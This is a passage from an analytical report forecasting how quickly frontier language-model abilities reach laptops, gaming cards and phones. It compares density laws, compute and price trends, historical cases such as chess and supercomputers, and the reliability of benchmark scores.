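Applying the same rate to today's frontier models is riskier. The densest models in the study were small, and Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open model in the set, was not among them. Xiao and colleagues explain that developers can rarely afford to train a model that large as thoroughly as a small one. Nobody has measured whether the size needed to match a trillion-parameter model shrinks as fast as the size needed to match a 7-billion-parameter model did.

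The reference curve can also exaggerate gains in density. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, but Xiao and colleagues compare every model with a reference trained on one trillion. In their equation, a reference model trained on a fixed amount of text can't get below a certain loss, however large it is. As a heavily trained small model approaches that loss, the size of the reference model needed to match it grows towards infinity, so a small gain in score produces an enormous gain in calculated density.

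Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Meta, for example, trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Developers can't keep multiplying their data at that pace, and there may be a minimum size for a model with a given ability. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to last "for a considerable period" because so much money is going into the field, but they also found that the rate changes. On MMLU, an older test of knowledge, density doubled about every 4.7 months before the release of ChatGPT and every 3.1 months after it.

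Density could appear to grow faster than it does if newer models have seen more of the test material in training. Xiao and colleagues left out models tuned for conversation partly because the tuning data may resemble the test questions, and they admit that some base models have the same problem.

The law is less informative about models that reason at length, because a small model can make up for its size by generating more text before it answers. The preprint suggests that future versions of the law should count the computation used per answer instead of parameters. A forecast about a cheap device needs both measures, because a model that fits in memory but needs 20,000 tokens to answer may be too slow to use.

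Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. The small Llama 3.2 models, for example, were less dense than Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that developers trained the compressed versions too little. Distillation can therefore bring an ability to a smaller model quickly without setting a new density record. This can make a large difference to forecast dates, as in January 2025, when distilled DeepSeek models matched o1-mini within days of R1's release.

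Xiao and colleagues also combine their law with improvements in chips. The computing power available for a given price doubles about every 2.1 years, and adding this to the growth in density shortens the doubling time to 88 days. This figure is too optimistic for predicting when a capability will reach laptops and graphics cards, because memory limits what fits on them more than computing power does, and the maximum memory of a MacBook Pro has been 128 GB since 2023.

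Osman cites the densing law to support his forecast that a model of GLM-5.2's class will run on an RTX 5090 in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so the required size has to halve 4.2 times to reach 40 billion. At 3.5 months per halving, that takes just under 15 months. Osman's 18 months correspond to a halving time of 4.3 months. His forecast, which he calls conservative, leaves a margin of only three months for a slower rate.

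### Estimates for training compute and price

Most other research on efficiency measures something other than model size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examines training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It uses results from 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The compute needed for a fixed quality of prediction halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This estimate covers only the first stage of training, before developers tune a model to follow instructions or reason.

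*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate, based on the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to find how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, then attributes any improvement that compute does not explain to better algorithms and data.

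The uncertainty ranges from no fall to a 50-fold fall, and most of it comes from the first step. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a 20-fold fall a year. The paper also excludes distilled models, which is reasonable for measuring how algorithms improve but omits one of the main ways small models catch up.

A cruder calculation includes distilled models and tracks the least training compute used so far to reach each score on a benchmark index. For models from 2023 to 2025, that compute fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the scores. The calculation probably overstates the pace, because newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks and many use more computation on each answer. A few models trained with an unusually small or large amount of compute can also change the result greatly.

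A third quantity, the price of reaching a given benchmark score, fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and October 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which combined token prices with the number of tokens each model used. For open-weight models alone, which any company can host, the improvement was about threefold a year after removing the fall in hardware prices.

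How fast prices fell also depended on the level of capability. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching scores in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. If model sizes follow the same pattern, a halving time measured on modest abilities would be too long for recent frontier abilities. This is speculative because prices can fall for reasons unrelated to model size.

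All of these rates can be written as halving times, which makes them look interchangeable:

| What falls, for a fixed level | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (densing law) | 11 times | 3.5 months |
| Training compute, text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 8.4 months |
| Training compute, Epoch AI's capability scale | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| Training compute, least used at each index score | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |
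| Price of running a benchmark | 5 to 10 times | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Price, open models, without hardware gains | 3 times | 7.6 months |

The formula gives a date of arrival only if d measures parameters, and only the top row does. The waits of 9 to 39 months that these rows would give for a 25-fold reduction are therefore not all forecasts of arrival.

Training compute is the easiest measure to confuse with model size. It is roughly six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens, so a developer can shrink a model and make up for it by training on more text. The largest model in Meta's first Llama series had 65 billion parameters, and training it on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has about an eighth as many parameters, but training it on 15 trillion tokens took more compute, about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

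Conversely, better methods can cut the training text a model needs without shrinking the model, so compute falls but the model is no easier to fit on a phone. Suppose the improvement in the 2024 study came equally from needing fewer parameters and less data. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, each would halve only every 16.8 months, and the 25-fold reduction would take 78 months instead of 39. The real split was probably less favourable, because in most of the study's comparisons between older and newer models, data efficiency contributed about seven or eight times as much as parameter efficiency. The authors warn that their results give no compelling evidence that "extremely small models" can match much larger ones.

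Price depends on how many tokens a model writes, how much of the model it uses for each token, what the hardware costs and how much profit the seller takes. Mixture-of-experts models lower the price per token without reducing the memory needed. Xiao and colleagues report that the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to $0.075 per million tokens between December 2022 and August 2024. The price halved every 2.6 months, faster than their estimate of how quickly the required model size halves, and they credit the difference to better software for running models.

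The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean the parameters it stores or the parameters it uses per token. Stored parameters are the better measure for forecasting whether a model will fit on a device. Osman compares Qwen 3.5-397B-A17B, which stores 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, with the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which came out two to three months later and beat it on several coding tests. That is a reduction of almost four halvings in stored parameters, although the newer model uses more parameters per token. The larger model still did better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, so this pair would give a far too optimistic rate for anyone who needs those abilities.

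These rates may change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. If progress comes in rare jumps like these, a constant halving time can fit a decade well and still be badly wrong about the next two years.

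### Efficiency also moves the frontier

A forecaster can use a halving time to estimate when a fixed level of capability will reach a device, which is different from when the device will catch up with the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the difference by describing two effects of falling training costs. More people can afford to reach a given level of performance, which they call the access effect, and a given investment buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

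The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a drop known as the access effect. But a company spending $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier than it could in 2017, so the biggest spenders tend to stay ahead while everyone else reaches the old standard.

Pilz and colleagues define both effects in terms of money spent on training, and owners of cheap devices don't usually train their own models. But the same reasoning applies to model size. A technique that lets a 40-billion-parameter model match a trillion-parameter one will often improve the trillion-parameter model too, so when laptops reach last year's frontier ability, data centres are already running more capable models.

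Larger models can make the wait longer even if the halving time stays the same. Kimi K3 needs about 2.3 more halvings to fit on the best card of 2026 than Llama 3.1 405B needed for the best card of 2024. The extra halvings add about 8 months to the wait if they take 3.5 months each, or about 14 months if they take six months each.

Pilz and colleagues caution that the leaders' advantage grows if they spend more, and training costs reportedly rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to as much as $100 million for GPT-4. They add that leaders keep many of their methods secret, so the developers of small open models may get an improvement late or have to rediscover it.

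By contrast, a performance ceiling lets cheaper systems catch up with the best ones. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and cheaper systems caught up once the best could hardly improve. On such tasks, the gap effectively closes when a cheap device can run a good enough model. In cyber attack and defence, each side gains from having the better model, so a defender with frontier access may still be ahead when attackers can run a model as capable as last year's best on their own machines.

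### Testing the formula on GPT-4

GPT-4 is old enough for a hindcast, which applies a forecasting method to past data to see whether it would have given the right date. Epoch AI's table has scores for the version of 14 June 2023 and gives its size as 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI never confirmed a size, and the table cites no source for the figure. Two small models can be compared with it:

| | Phi 3 Medium | Gemma 2 27B |
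|---|---|---|
| Release | 23 April 2024 | 24 June 2024 |
| Parameters | 14 billion | 27 billion |
| GPQA Diamond (GPT-4: 31) | 33 | 36 |
| LM Arena (GPT-4: 1,275) | 1,201 | 1,286 |
| Months after GPT-4 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| Halvings from 1.8 trillion | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Implied halving time | 1.5 months | 2.0 months |

Phi 3 Medium passed GPT-4 on science questions after ten months but trailed it by 74 points in users' votes, which implies that users would prefer its answer to GPT-4's about 40% of the time. Gemma 2 27B passed GPT-4 on both measures after a year. Counting from GPT-4's original release in March 2023 would raise the implied halving times to 1.9 and 2.5 months.

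A forecaster who used the densing law in June 2023 would have predicted the match nine months too late. Shrinking from 1.8 trillion parameters to 28 billion, the limit for a 24 GB card, takes 6.0 halvings. At 3.5 months each, the predicted date would have been March 2025, but the match came in June 2024. A halving time of six months would have given June 2026, and a halving time of twelve months would have given June 2029.

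The apparent halving time of six to eight weeks is too short, most likely because the starting size of 1.8 trillion parameters is too high for this comparison. Many people believe GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, in which case it stored far more parameters than a dense model of the same ability would need. If the true halving time was 3.5 months, the Gemma match implies that GPT-4 was equivalent to a well-made model of about 310 billion parameters, and the Phi match implies about 110 billion. These estimates differ by almost a factor of three because the two tests set different standards.

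The GPQA match is also weak evidence of equal ability. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%, not far below GPT-4's 31%. Llama 3 8B, released five days before Phi 3 Medium, scored 30% with just over half as many parameters.

Comparing models with published sizes avoids having to guess GPT-4's size. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a distilled model with 33 billion parameters that scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, 74 on MMLU-Pro and 41 on the Artificial Analysis index. Four months later, another DeepSeek model with 8.2 billion parameters scored 61, 74 and 42. The required size therefore halved twice in about four months, or once every 2.1 months. However, this is a single favourable pair, and DeepSeek had improved the large model it distilled from in the meantime.

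The required model size seems to have shrunk more slowly when capability is measured by users' votes. By August 2025, the smallest model in Epoch AI's table to match Gemma 2 27B's rating was gpt-oss-20b, which the table lists at 22 billion parameters. Based on these ratings alone, the required size fell by less than a fifth in 13 months. The actual decline was probably larger, because the table has no rating for several strong small models, including Qwen3 14B. Still, the difference suggests that a halving time measured on science and mathematics questions may not hold for the broader mix of things people ask a chatbot.

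The lag method has an advantage for models like GPT-4 because it doesn't require a starting size. The halving-time method works best when it starts from an open model, whose size is public. For a closed frontier model, a forecaster can wait until an open model matches its capability and start from that model's size, or use a range of starting sizes. For example, if GPT-4's effective size in June 2023 was between 110 billion and 1.8 trillion parameters, a halving time of 3.5 months gives a forecast for the 24 GB card of between January 2024 and March 2025.

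### Two years on a 128 GB laptop

Holding the device fixed and watching what it can run is another way to see the trend. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* does this for the most expensive MacBook Pro, with all scores converted to version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

| Date | Best open model chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
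| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The March 2025 entry should be at least 16, because Qwen 2.5 72B still ran on the laptop. With or without that correction, almost nothing changed between October 2024 and the summer of 2025, and nearly all the progress came in two jumps.

The August 2025 jump came from gpt-oss-120B. Until then, speed had limited the size of model the laptop could run, which left some of its memory unused. Because gpt-oss-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, it could use that memory and still run fast enough. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B arrived within days of each other in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, and it fits on the laptop because the developer antirez published a copy with most of the weights compressed to about two bits each. Qwen3.6-27B scored within a point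 of it with about a tenth of the parameters.

The best model on the laptop grew from 70 to 284 billion parameters while the size needed for a fixed level of capability shrank. The series combines gains in capability per parameter with gains from fitting more parameters into the same machine, by storing each one in fewer bits and by using sparse models. Both of these methods have limited room left. Going from four bits per parameter to two halves the memory needed, but only once, and a laptop whose memory is already full can't gain much more from sparse models.

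The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, but an index score has no natural zero, so its ratios mean little. If Artificial Analysis added 20 points to every score, the same models would go from 30 to 67 and the doubling time would become 21 months. Another 12 months at the article's rate would take the score from 47 to 102, but the index is built from test scores that can't go above 100. The article predicts about 75 for May 2027, which doesn't follow from its own rate.

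Points are a better unit than doublings because scores tend to rise by a roughly steady amount each time a model's effective size doubles, at least in the middle of a test's range. Exponential progress in efficiency therefore produces a fairly straight line in points. Scores on the laptop rose 37 points in two years, but the jumps were so large that the average rate is a poor guide to any particular month.

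The same scores can also be used to estimate how quickly the parameter count needed for a fixed score halves. gpt-oss-120B scored 33 in August 2025 with 117 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 46 less than nine months later with 27 billion. The parameter count therefore halved 2.1 times, or about once every four months. The halving time for a score of 33 should be shorter, because Qwen3.6-27B scored well above that, provided that no smaller model had already reached 33 in August 2025. However, Qwen3.6-27B is dense and therefore slower. An M4 Max can run it at no more than about 32 tokens per second, compared with 40 to 60 for gpt-oss-120B.

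## Reasoning from how earlier technologies reached cheap hardware

A third method is to study older computing abilities that have moved from expensive machines to cheap ones. The forecaster works out how long each move took and why, then asks whether the same causes apply to language models.

Earlier technologies are useful here mainly because the language-model record is so short. The densing law rests on models released since February 2023, and Epoch AI's study of gaming cards ends in August 2025. These data can't show what happens when chips improve more slowly or a popular technique stops producing gains. Chess programs and supercomputers have decades of records, covering many generations of chips. Those records also provide a check on short trends. If Epoch AI's LM Arena slopes held, the lag on gaming cards would reach zero in under three years, but no lag closed like that in the older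 cases.

### Chess, from Deep Blue to a phone

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips, which together searched about 200 million positions per second. Kasparov had an Elo rating of about 2815, and the result put Deep Blue at about 2875. (A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should score about 76%.) Hsu, who designed the chips, warned against taking Deep Blue's rating too seriously because it had played only six games.

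Hsu was starting a company to build a chess chip for consumers, and he forecast that it could let a desktop computer beat the champion "as early as the year 2000". In his slides for *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he suggested that a small array of chips plugged into a PC could do it if a single chip couldn't. No such chip played a champion. Desktop computers reached champion level years later, with software running on general-purpose processors.

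In October 2002, the program Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Its publisher, ChessBase, says it ran on eight Pentium 3 processors and searched about three million positions per second. The two met again in Bonn in late 2006, and Deep Fritz won 4–2, according to the International Chess Federation's notice *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). In one game, Kramnik could have drawn but overlooked a checkmate in one move and lost. A draw there would have made the score 3.5–2.5, the same as Deep Blue's.

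Sources differ on the computer used in Bonn. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, describes a server that searched about 9.5 million positions per second, while a caption in ChessBase's *Historical riddle* names a Fujitsu Siemens machine with a Core Duo processor. The blog post *Chess* reports 4.45 million positions per second on a home-built PC with a Core 2 Duo, a little under half the server's speed. Chess programmers often estimate that halving the speed lowers a program's rating by about 70 points, so a good home PC would have been only slightly weaker than the server.

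Phones followed in August 2009, when Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires on an HTC Touch HD with a 528 MHz processor. *Mercosur Cup 2009*, published by HIARCS, which made the program's chess engine, reports nine wins, one draw and a performance rating of 2938, above Kasparov's peak. But the opponents' ratings averaged only 2427, and one more draw in place of a win would have lowered the phone's performance rating to about 2810. A Swedish list gives a steadier figure because it rates chess computers over many games. HIARCS says an earlier version of the engine reached 2749 on that list in September 2009, a record for a handheld device but below Kasparov's rating in 1997.

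Even in chess, where results are clear, the date when computers reached a given level depends on how that level is defined. Hsu notes that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes per player, but that none won at tournament speed until 11 years later. Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, lost 4.5–1.5 to a PC program in fast games but beat the same program 1.5–0.5 in slow ones.

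### How much came from hardware and how much from software

Search speeds give a rough split of the gain from 1997 to 2006. Hsu found that when a fault slowed one of his chips to 7 to 14% of its normal speed, it searched about as fast as the best commercial program on a PC of the time. That implies the PC searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. Deep Blue was therefore 570 to 1,430 times faster, a gap of roughly 9 to 10.5 doublings.

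By the match in Bonn, Deep Fritz searched 27 to 68 times as many positions as the 1997 PC, which accounts for about five or six of those doublings. It still searched only 1/21 as many as Deep Blue, and better software made up for the remaining 4.4 doublings. If search speed had kept improving at the same pace but programs had not improved, a PC would have needed about 17 years to match Deep Blue, instead of nine and a half. This is only an estimate, because programs do different amounts of work on each position.

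On these numbers, the software gain was 70 to 90% as large as the hardware gain. That fits with *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which estimated that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware in the areas it studied. It also found that progress mostly came in small steps and looked fairly smooth over several years.

Other experiments ran a newer chess program at the speeds of older computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) estimated that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994. A 2021 revision, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds measured on real processors and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the programs of their own time didn't reach that level until about 2006.

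An ordinary PC in the year of the Deep Blue match was therefore fast enough to play like Kasparov, but nobody had written a good enough program for it. For anyone preparing defences, the most important lesson from the chess case is probably that a laptop already in use could likewise gain an ability through a download alone.

Better software can't make up for a computer that is too slow, though. hippke had copies of Stockfish play each other, repeatedly halving the number of positions searched per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered the rating by just 14 points. The first eight halvings together lowered it by 500 points, but the next four lowered it by another 900.

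In *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern computer. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal hardware, drawing 18 and winning none. The result implied that modern hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, out of a gap of 1,215 between Rebel on a 1994 Pentium and Stockfish on a 2020 PC. Hardware thus explained about 23% of the gain over roughly 25 years. In a similar comparison for 2013 to 2021, it explained 30 to 50%. Hardware's share shrinks over longer periods because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the last.

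The split between hardware and software progress also depends on which changes first. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed testing new software on old hardware as well as old software on new hardware, since new programs may depend on fast machines. hippke's measurements put Stockfish 8 at about 2980 on a 75 MHz Pentium, about 560 points above Rebel on a 90 MHz one. Installing the new program on an old computer therefore raised the rating about twice as much as moving the old program to a new computer. A claim that "hardware gave a quarter of the progress" means little unless it specifies the comparison.

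### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations. Deep Blue ranked only 259th in June 1997, according to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, because its chess chips did not help it solve the equations.

The top machine on that list, ASCI Red, was the first to exceed one teraflop, or a trillion arithmetic operations per second. By June 2005, eight years after ASCI Red took first place, all 500 machines on the list exceeded one teraflop. The lag between first and 500th place was longer for one petaflop, or a thousand teraflops. Roadrunner led the list in June 2008 with just over one petaflop, and the machine in 500th place passed that mark 11 years later, in June 2019.

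The wait for the current step looks much longer. In June 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the list to exceed one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. Three years later, the machine in 500th place reached about 2.4 petaflops. Performance at that rank doubled about every 17 months between 2005 and 2019, but the next doubling took nearly five years. At the recent pace, 500th place would take about four decades to reach an exaflop. The pace could change again, but a forecast that assumed a constant eight-year lag would have been badly wrong.

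Personal computers took even longer to reach a teraflop. Nvidia's GTX Titan, a $999 gaming card released in February 2013, had a theoretical peak of about 1.3 teraflops in double precision, the high-accuracy arithmetic that the TOP500 test uses. That was almost 16 years after ASCI Red topped the list, and the card's actual speed would be somewhat below its theoretical peak. The RTX 5090 of 2025 is barely faster in double precision, because Nvidia now designs gaming cards for less precise calculations. Nvidia advertises more than three petaflops for the same card with the 4-bit numbers that AI models can use, so whether a home computer has reached a petaflop depends on the precision used.

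### Image recognition

Image recognition is a closer comparison to language models because its ability also comes from a trained neural network. AI Impacts, summarising Grace's work, noted that accuracy gains had diminished steeply in many areas of machine learning, but that progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. A major advance came in autumn 2012, when a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet photo classification contest by a wide margin.

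Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. This gain was in training, but a network must also use little memory and run quickly to be practical on a phone.

Researchers designed smaller networks for phones and other limited devices. SqueezeNet, published in February 2016, matched AlexNet's accuracy with about one-fiftieth of its 60 million parameters. The number of parameters needed for that accuracy had halved about every seven months, more than twice as fast as training compute. Google's MobileNet, published in April 2017, came within a percentage point of the accuracy of VGG-16, a leading network from September 2014. It used 4.2 million parameters instead of 138 million, a halving about every six months.

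These halving times fall between the fast and slow rates proposed for language models. Unlike frontier language models, however, AlexNet could run on a home computer from the start, because its creators trained it on two gaming cards. Its parameters took up about 240 MB, which a good phone of 2012 could store, although the network would have run slowly. The dates for SqueezeNet and MobileNet therefore show when phones could run such networks comfortably, and phones could probably run them slowly before then.

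### Comparing the completed cases

| Ability | First date | Cheap-device date | Years | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the chess champion in a match | May 1997 | December 2006, PC-class hardware | 9.6 | Faster processors and better software |
| A champion-level chess result | May 1997 | August 2009, phone | 12.3 | Better software and faster phone chips |
| One teraflop in double precision | June 1997 | February 2013, gaming card | 15.7 | Chip scaling |
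| AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | Autumn 2012 | February 2016, network small enough for phones | 3.3 | Smaller network designs |
| VGG-16's accuracy, within one point | September 2014 | April 2017, phone | 2.6 | Smaller network designs |

The waits are much shorter in the last two rows, and a gaming card could run a model at GPT-4's level after about a year. Waits seem to have been long when progress depended on faster chips and short when designers could make the software smaller. The table is weak evidence that lags have been shrinking for decades, because the rows cover different abilities and devices, and the image networks started out far smaller than Deep Blue or ASCI Red.

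The table also includes only abilities that reached cheap devices, so it leaves out those that have not yet done so, such as a petaflop in double precision. Averaging the five waits would therefore underestimate the typical lag, just as leaving out the unmatched o1 scores did for language models.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Chess has a fixed goal and an exact score. IBM retired its chess computer to the Smithsonian after the 1997 match, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, so its result remained a fixed target. Language models have no equally definite measure of success. The date on which a gaming card first matched o1-mini varied by more than three months depending on the test and the card. That variation is a large share of a lag of four to eight months, though it would matter little in a lag of nine years.

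Memory is a more serious difference. hippke found that the amount of memory has very little effect on Stockfish's strength, and a slow computer can compensate by searching for longer. For a language model, memory is the main limit. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a neural network, is also less suited to old hardware than Stockfish. It needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and hippke noted that some old machines might not be able to run larger networks at all. Today's laptops may therefore have less unused potential than the PCs of 1997 had.

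Supercomputer performance reached cheap hardware mainly because chips got faster and cheaper, and that progress has slowed. A forecaster who expects hardware to close the gap for language models should expect a longer wait than the eight years once seen in the TOP500. Memory in cheap devices follows a separate trend, though.

Another difference points to a shorter wait for language models. Fritz's programmers could study Deep Blue's very few published games, but they couldn't copy the chess knowledge built into its chips. The developer of a small language model can distil a large open one, as DeepSeek did within days of releasing R1. This is the best reason to doubt that language models will take as long as chess did, but it holds only if developers can use a strong model's outputs.

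### Combining history with a measured lag

For gaming cards, the measured lag deserves far more weight than the historical cases because it describes the kind of model and device being forecast, and the main causes of the long historical waits don't carry over directly. Averaging one year with nine to forecast five would discard most of the information in the recent data.

How much the older cases should influence the forecast depends on how uncertain they are. Suppose they suggest a lag of eight years, but the true figure could easily be four times higher or lower, while the measured lag for AI is 12 months, give or take a factor of 1.5. Because the uncertainty is in multiples, the calculation averages the logarithms of the two lags, weighting each by 1 ÷ (logarithm of its uncertainty factor)². The older cases get only 8% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 14 months.

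History gets more weight for phones, where the measured evidence is weaker. If Tunguz's lag of 23 months for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of three, history gets a weight of 39% and the combined estimate rises to 40 months. The weights depend heavily on the uncertainty factors, which are judgements. A forecaster who thinks distillation makes the older cases nearly irrelevant would give history a wider range, which would bring the phone estimate back towards two years.

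## Whether matching a benchmark means matching the ability

Measured lags and halving times are both based on test scores. Forecasters disagree about whether a small model that matches a frontier model's score can do the same work.

Sceptics say that developers train small open models for the public tests, so the models reach the scores before they reach the ability. The crudest way to do this is to train on leaked questions. A subtler way is to build many practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's and train the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that model makers can "easily hill climb" public tests this way. They are referring to models of every size, but Epoch AI has warned that developers of small open models are more likely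 to tune for particular benchmarks.

How much this matters for a date depends on how fast the frontier moves. If tuning adds b points to a small model's score without adding ability, and the frontier gains f points a year, the measured lag is too short by:

error in the lag = b ÷ f years

The frontier gains about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so 4 undeserved points would make the measured lag about 3.4 months too short. A measured lag of 12 months would then mean a true lag of more than 15. As long as b and f stay the same, every measured lag is too short by the same amount, so tuning could explain a lag that shrinks over the years only if developers did more of it over time.

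Other forecasters reply that people who use the models also see them catching up quickly. In August 2026, Willison compared Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with models of hundreds of billions of parameters and called it "truly astonishing". PYMNTS, a news site covering payments, reports that Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 financial professionals, and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

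People also use open models heavily. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the hosting company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Low prices explain some of this use, but few customers would pay for models that only did well on tests.

However, most of this evidence concerns open models that are far too large for a laptop. Cloutier and colleagues also give an example that supports the sceptics. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

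### What happened when more of the test became private

A private test is harder to train for, because developers haven't seen the questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. According to PYMNTS, it rebuilt the index so that laboratories can't train on most of the test. Private tasks or hidden answers make up 60% of the new version's weight, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

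The best open model was 3 points behind the best closed one on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, however. The best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, which put them 26 points behind Claude.

The 26-point gap lasted about a week, until Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The top score has also changed. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 59 on 30 October, but by mid-November Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 above Gemini.

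IT之家 concludes that version 5 removed score gains that came from optimising models for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis changed much more than how private the tests are. The weights below come from Artificial Analysis, and the last column is partly inferred from its descriptions. The weights of the tests marked "yes" add up to the reported 60%.

| Test | Task | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 | Private tasks or hidden answers |
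|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual recall without invented answers | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt | Physics problems (a harder subset in version 5) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | None | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a computer's command line | 10% | 10% | No |
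| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work on a command line | None | 15% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard expert questions | None | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 10% | 5% | No |
| Four tests since removed | Office work, scientific code, long texts, expert questions | 35% | None | No |

If the first four tests were as private in version 4.3 as before, the private share rose only from 45% to 60%, all because of FrontierCode. Open models did fairly well on that test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of the closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and GPT-6 Luna at 25.2%, although Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than all three.

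The widest gaps that IT之家 mentions are on two tests that appear to be public. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The test has a 10% weight, so this gap accounts for 3.1 index points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. Opus can't have scored higher than Astra, so this test accounts for at most 4.4 points between Opus and Kimi. Together, the two tests could explain up to 7.5 of the 12 points.

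The scoring has also become stricter. A change to a FrontierCode project scores zero if it fails any check that would stop the project's maintainers from accepting it. GDP.pdf gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion, and its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria, about 13 each. If one model meets 95% of criteria and another 90%, with mistakes falling at random, they would fully pass about 52% and 26% of the tasks, so a 5-point difference becomes a 26-point one. Tests on which one serious mistake can fail the whole task make up half of version 5, up from a quarter of version 4.3.

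The wider gap is still real, because someone who hands over a whole job also needs every part of it to be right. But in that case the gap shows that open models are less reliable on long tasks, which is a different problem from having trained for the test.

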